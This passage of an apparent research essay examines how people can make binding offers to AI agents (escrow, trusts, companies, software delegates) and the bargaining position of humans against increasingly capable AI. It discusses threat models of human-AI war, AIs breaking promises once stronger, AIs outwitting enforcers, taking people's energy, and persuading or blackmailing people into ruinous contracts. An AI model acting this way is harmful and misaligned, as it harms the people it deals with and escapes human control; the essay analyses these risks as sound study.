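If this is right, the legal limits matter less than the case for a human disadvantage suggests, since no law stops people from being trustworthy. But this does little to help the bookkeeper, who has only a few past employers to vouch for her. Nardo's examples of people an AI system might trust are mostly well-known researchers and writers, who have left a long public record for it to judge them by.

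People of good character may also become less trustworthy as the sums grow. In a comment on Nardo's proposal, the reader eggsyntax suggested that an escrow agent should hold the money while the trusted people only decide whether the system has earned it. This would remove their temptation to keep the money, but the company would have to put it in escrow at the start.

A harder problem is that the AI system may be unable to tell whether any of these arrangements exist. The company controls much of what the system sees and could invent the contracts, the trustees and their emails. Nardo admitted to having no clever solution. A system that can browse the internet freely and talk to people on video would be harder to fool, but also harder to supervise. The problem would remain even if people could bind themselves completely, because a contract of lifelong service is as easy to fake as a contract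 for money.

### One offer secured in four ways

Much of what an AI agent might want from people is money, computing power or data, and people can pledge these without pledging themselves. The cabinetmaker could therefore do more than give her word. Suppose she will owe the 6,000 dollars in six months if another workshop builds a sample cupboard from the designs and it passes a test. The agent wants computing time, so the money will go directly to a company that sells it, which also avoids the problem that the agent cannot own a bank account. If she goes bankrupt in the fourth month, a bare promise would leave the agent with nothing.

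She could pay the money now to an escrow firm that must pass it on if the sample succeeds and return it otherwise. In an American bankruptcy, her trustee normally takes over only her remaining rights, here the right to a refund if the sample fails. The trustee may delay the payment while a court examines the arrangement, and can challenge it if she was already insolvent when she set it up and received too little in return. The agent's lack of legal standing could still matter, since the trustee might argue that a promise from something that cannot make a contract was worth nothing.

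A person who makes an offer to an AI agent could give the money to a trustee to spend on the agent's computing time. Money held in trust is not the trustee's own, so the trustee's creditors cannot take it. The giver's creditors normally cannot take it either, if she was solvent when she gave it and kept no right to take it back. But a private trust usually needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court. Many American states make exceptions for trusts that care for a pet or serve some other purpose, and let the trust document name a person to enforce them. A court might or might not extend these exceptions to a trust for an AI agent.

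A trust would also fix a weakness in Weil's scheme. If an intermediary receives the money outright, the money legally belongs to the intermediary, because the promise to the AI system has no legal force. If the intermediary then goes bankrupt, its creditors could take the money.

Third, she could set up a company, put 6,000 dollars into it and have it promise to pay the computing supplier. Her bankruptcy would not bankrupt the company. Her shares would go to her creditors, but the company would have to pay its own debts before its shareholders received anything. Unlike escrow, this arrangement would not keep the money separate, so the company might spend it on something else first or run up other debts. She could reduce that risk by giving the supplier a claim on the company's bank account as collateral.

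Finally, she could use a software delegate, a program that pays on her behalf under terms she cannot change. The Airlock designed by Ciliberto and colleagues could hold the money and release it on proof that the sample had passed. Anyone could host the Airlock, because both sides check the software it runs and so need not trust the host. The two sides would have to agree in advance who would judge the sample, because no proof can establish that a cupboard door hangs straight.

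The program would pay even if she changed her mind or went bankrupt. But if a bankruptcy court decided that the money belonged to her creditors, it could order the computing supplier to give it back.

All four arrangements can therefore survive her bankruptcy if she sets them up while solvent and gets fair value in return. So can a prepaid account for computing time. Data needs a little more care, for the same reason the varnish recipe does, but she could send an encrypted copy and leave the key in escrow.

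These arrangements make 6,000 dollars that she already has easier to rely on, but they create no wealth, and she cannot use the money in the meantime. Someone without savings has nothing to put into escrow and can offer only future earnings, which bankruptcy can free from creditors' claims. A company could promise a share of its sales for twenty years, but if the sales depend on her work, she can leave and the promise will be worth very little.

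They also cannot supply the work itself. Suppose the agent wants her to maintain its servers for three years and would lose 40,000 dollars if she left halfway. She could put 10,000 dollars in escrow and forfeit it if she leaves early. If another employer then offered her 15,000 dollars more, she would give up the deposit and leave. No trustee, company or program can make her come to work, and the law does not let anyone else force her to.

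How much her freedom to leave matters depends on whether the agent needs her in particular. If it can find someone just as good within a week, it can buy three years of maintenance one month at a time and lose little if she leaves. If only she knows how the machines work, the legal limits do create a problem for the agent, and money may not solve it.

### What the limits protect people from

A person who could sign everything away would also have more to lose if someone talked or frightened her into signing. This danger grows if AI systems are more persuasive than people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

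Suppose a skilled human can talk one person in a thousand into the worst contract the law allows, and an AI system can persuade three in a thousand. If the cabinetmaker can lose only the 12,000 dollars of property that is not exempt, the average loss per person approached in her position is 12 dollars with the human and 36 dollars with the AI system. If she could also make an unbreakable pledge of 1,000 dollars a month for twenty years, she could lose 252,000 dollars, and the averages would be 252 dollars and 756 dollars. The legal limit is therefore worth more to her against a better persuader, since it saves an average of 240 dollars with the human and 720 dollars with the AI system.

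This comparison holds only if success with donations carries over to contracts, which it may not. Most people would think harder about twenty years of payments than about a gift to charity. The limits on self-binding also do nothing to prevent losses from donations. If a persuasive system gets the cabinetmaker to hand over her savings, a rule that protects her future wages will not recover the money.

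Legal limits on binding oneself also protect people against extortion. A court will set aside a contract that someone signed under threat, but the victim has to prove the threat and may be unable to find out who made it. If the law voids the promise no matter who asked for it, she doesn't have to do either. Such a rule also gives people less reason to make the threat, just as the secret ballot gives them less reason to threaten voters.

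In a comment on Nardo's proposal, Stephen Fowler raised a related worry that research on binding promises to AI systems would make credible blackmail more likely and give such systems more ways to manipulate society. He also feared that people would feel most obliged to the systems that were best at manipulating them. Nardo's scheme partly protects against this by paying only after people have checked what the system did and how it would spend the money. Nardo would also withhold large resources from AI systems until the world was much safer. Small payments could come sooner if the spending was sure to be harmless, such as giving 100 dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation at the request of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

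Someone who wanted the freedom to bind herself could answer that a waiting period and an independent lawyer would protect her well enough. The law already uses such safeguards when a debtor revives an old debt after filing for bankruptcy, and they would probably stop many rash promises. But a waiting period is less useful if the system that persuaded her can keep talking to her during it, and the lawyer may see her only once. This is some reason to keep an absolute limit on the most dangerous promises, even though the limit denies a few people a bargain they have considered carefully.

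### When one side keeps getting stronger

The largest commitment problem between people and AI systems may have little to do with which contracts any one person can sign. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and AIs that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. If each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would therefore prefer a peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

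Now suppose the AIs are growing stronger and will later have a nine-in-ten chance of winning. Fighting would then give them 72 per cent on average and humans only 8, so a later bargain might leave humans with little more than 8. The AIs could promise today never to use this advantage, but once they are stronger they will have no reason to keep the promise. Humans who expect this may prefer to fight now, while the odds are even.

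Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this idea by giving humans a milder option than war, which is to halt the move to more capable AI. They will halt it if they expect the next bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. Both sides may lose from this, because more capable AI could produce enough to make everyone better off. The AI could avoid the loss if it could bind itself to a later division, but any device for doing so would have to bind an AI that might one day outwit the people enforcing it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while humans still have leverage.

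In the model, leverage comes from what humans supply and from the damage they could do. Let s be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let n be the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation, and c the fraction that humans could cost it if bargaining failed. An AI that cares nothing for people will agree to leave them better off than before only if

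n + c > s.

Suppose humans need 20 per cent of resources. If the AI would lose 40 per cent of its output without them, they can keep their 20 per cent without threatening anyone. Suppose the AI later needs them for only 5 per cent of its output, but they could still threaten to destroy another 25 per cent. The total is 30 per cent, which is still enough. If the AI's potential output then grows tenfold and humans can do only as much damage as before, that damage falls to 2.5 per cent of output and the total to 7.5 per cent, which is too little. From then on, humans can stay as well off as they were only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable.

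Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers even if it could do the job better itself. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it might prefer to take theirs. The economics writer Noah Smith makes a similar argument. Mohseni replies that it shows only that humans add something to what the AI produces, not that they add enough to cover the share they need. The reply seems right, though it leaves open how soon the contribution would become too small.

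Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful, even about an AI far stronger than people. If several such systems compete, people can flee from one that takes too much. A single patient system will leave people enough to stay productive, because it can then take more later. If it has no long-term interest in them, they can still threaten to produce only what they need to survive. The AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so it may have to pay for them in advance. But all this depends on the AI wanting what people make, and Mohseni expects that it won't.

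Changing the law on personal contracts would not solve the problem, because nobody can rely on the AI's promise. Even if the cabinetmaker could sell forty years of her labour, a stronger AI would have no more reason to keep its agreement with her. She also cannot promise on behalf of everyone else that humans will never halt the AI's development.

Such a change might even weaken people's position. In Mohseni's model, humans who supply something the AI needs gain from doing so only if the AI cannot get the same thing from other humans. When identical groups compete to supply it, each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. If workers could give up the right to leave, the same competition could push them into doing so, as it did the ten applicants for eight jobs.

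The protections Thompson describes include moving to a rival and withholding future work, and anyone who signed a lifelong contract of service would give up both. The law can preserve them only while it still restrains the AI and the people who control it. While it does, the right to quit is part of people's bargaining power.
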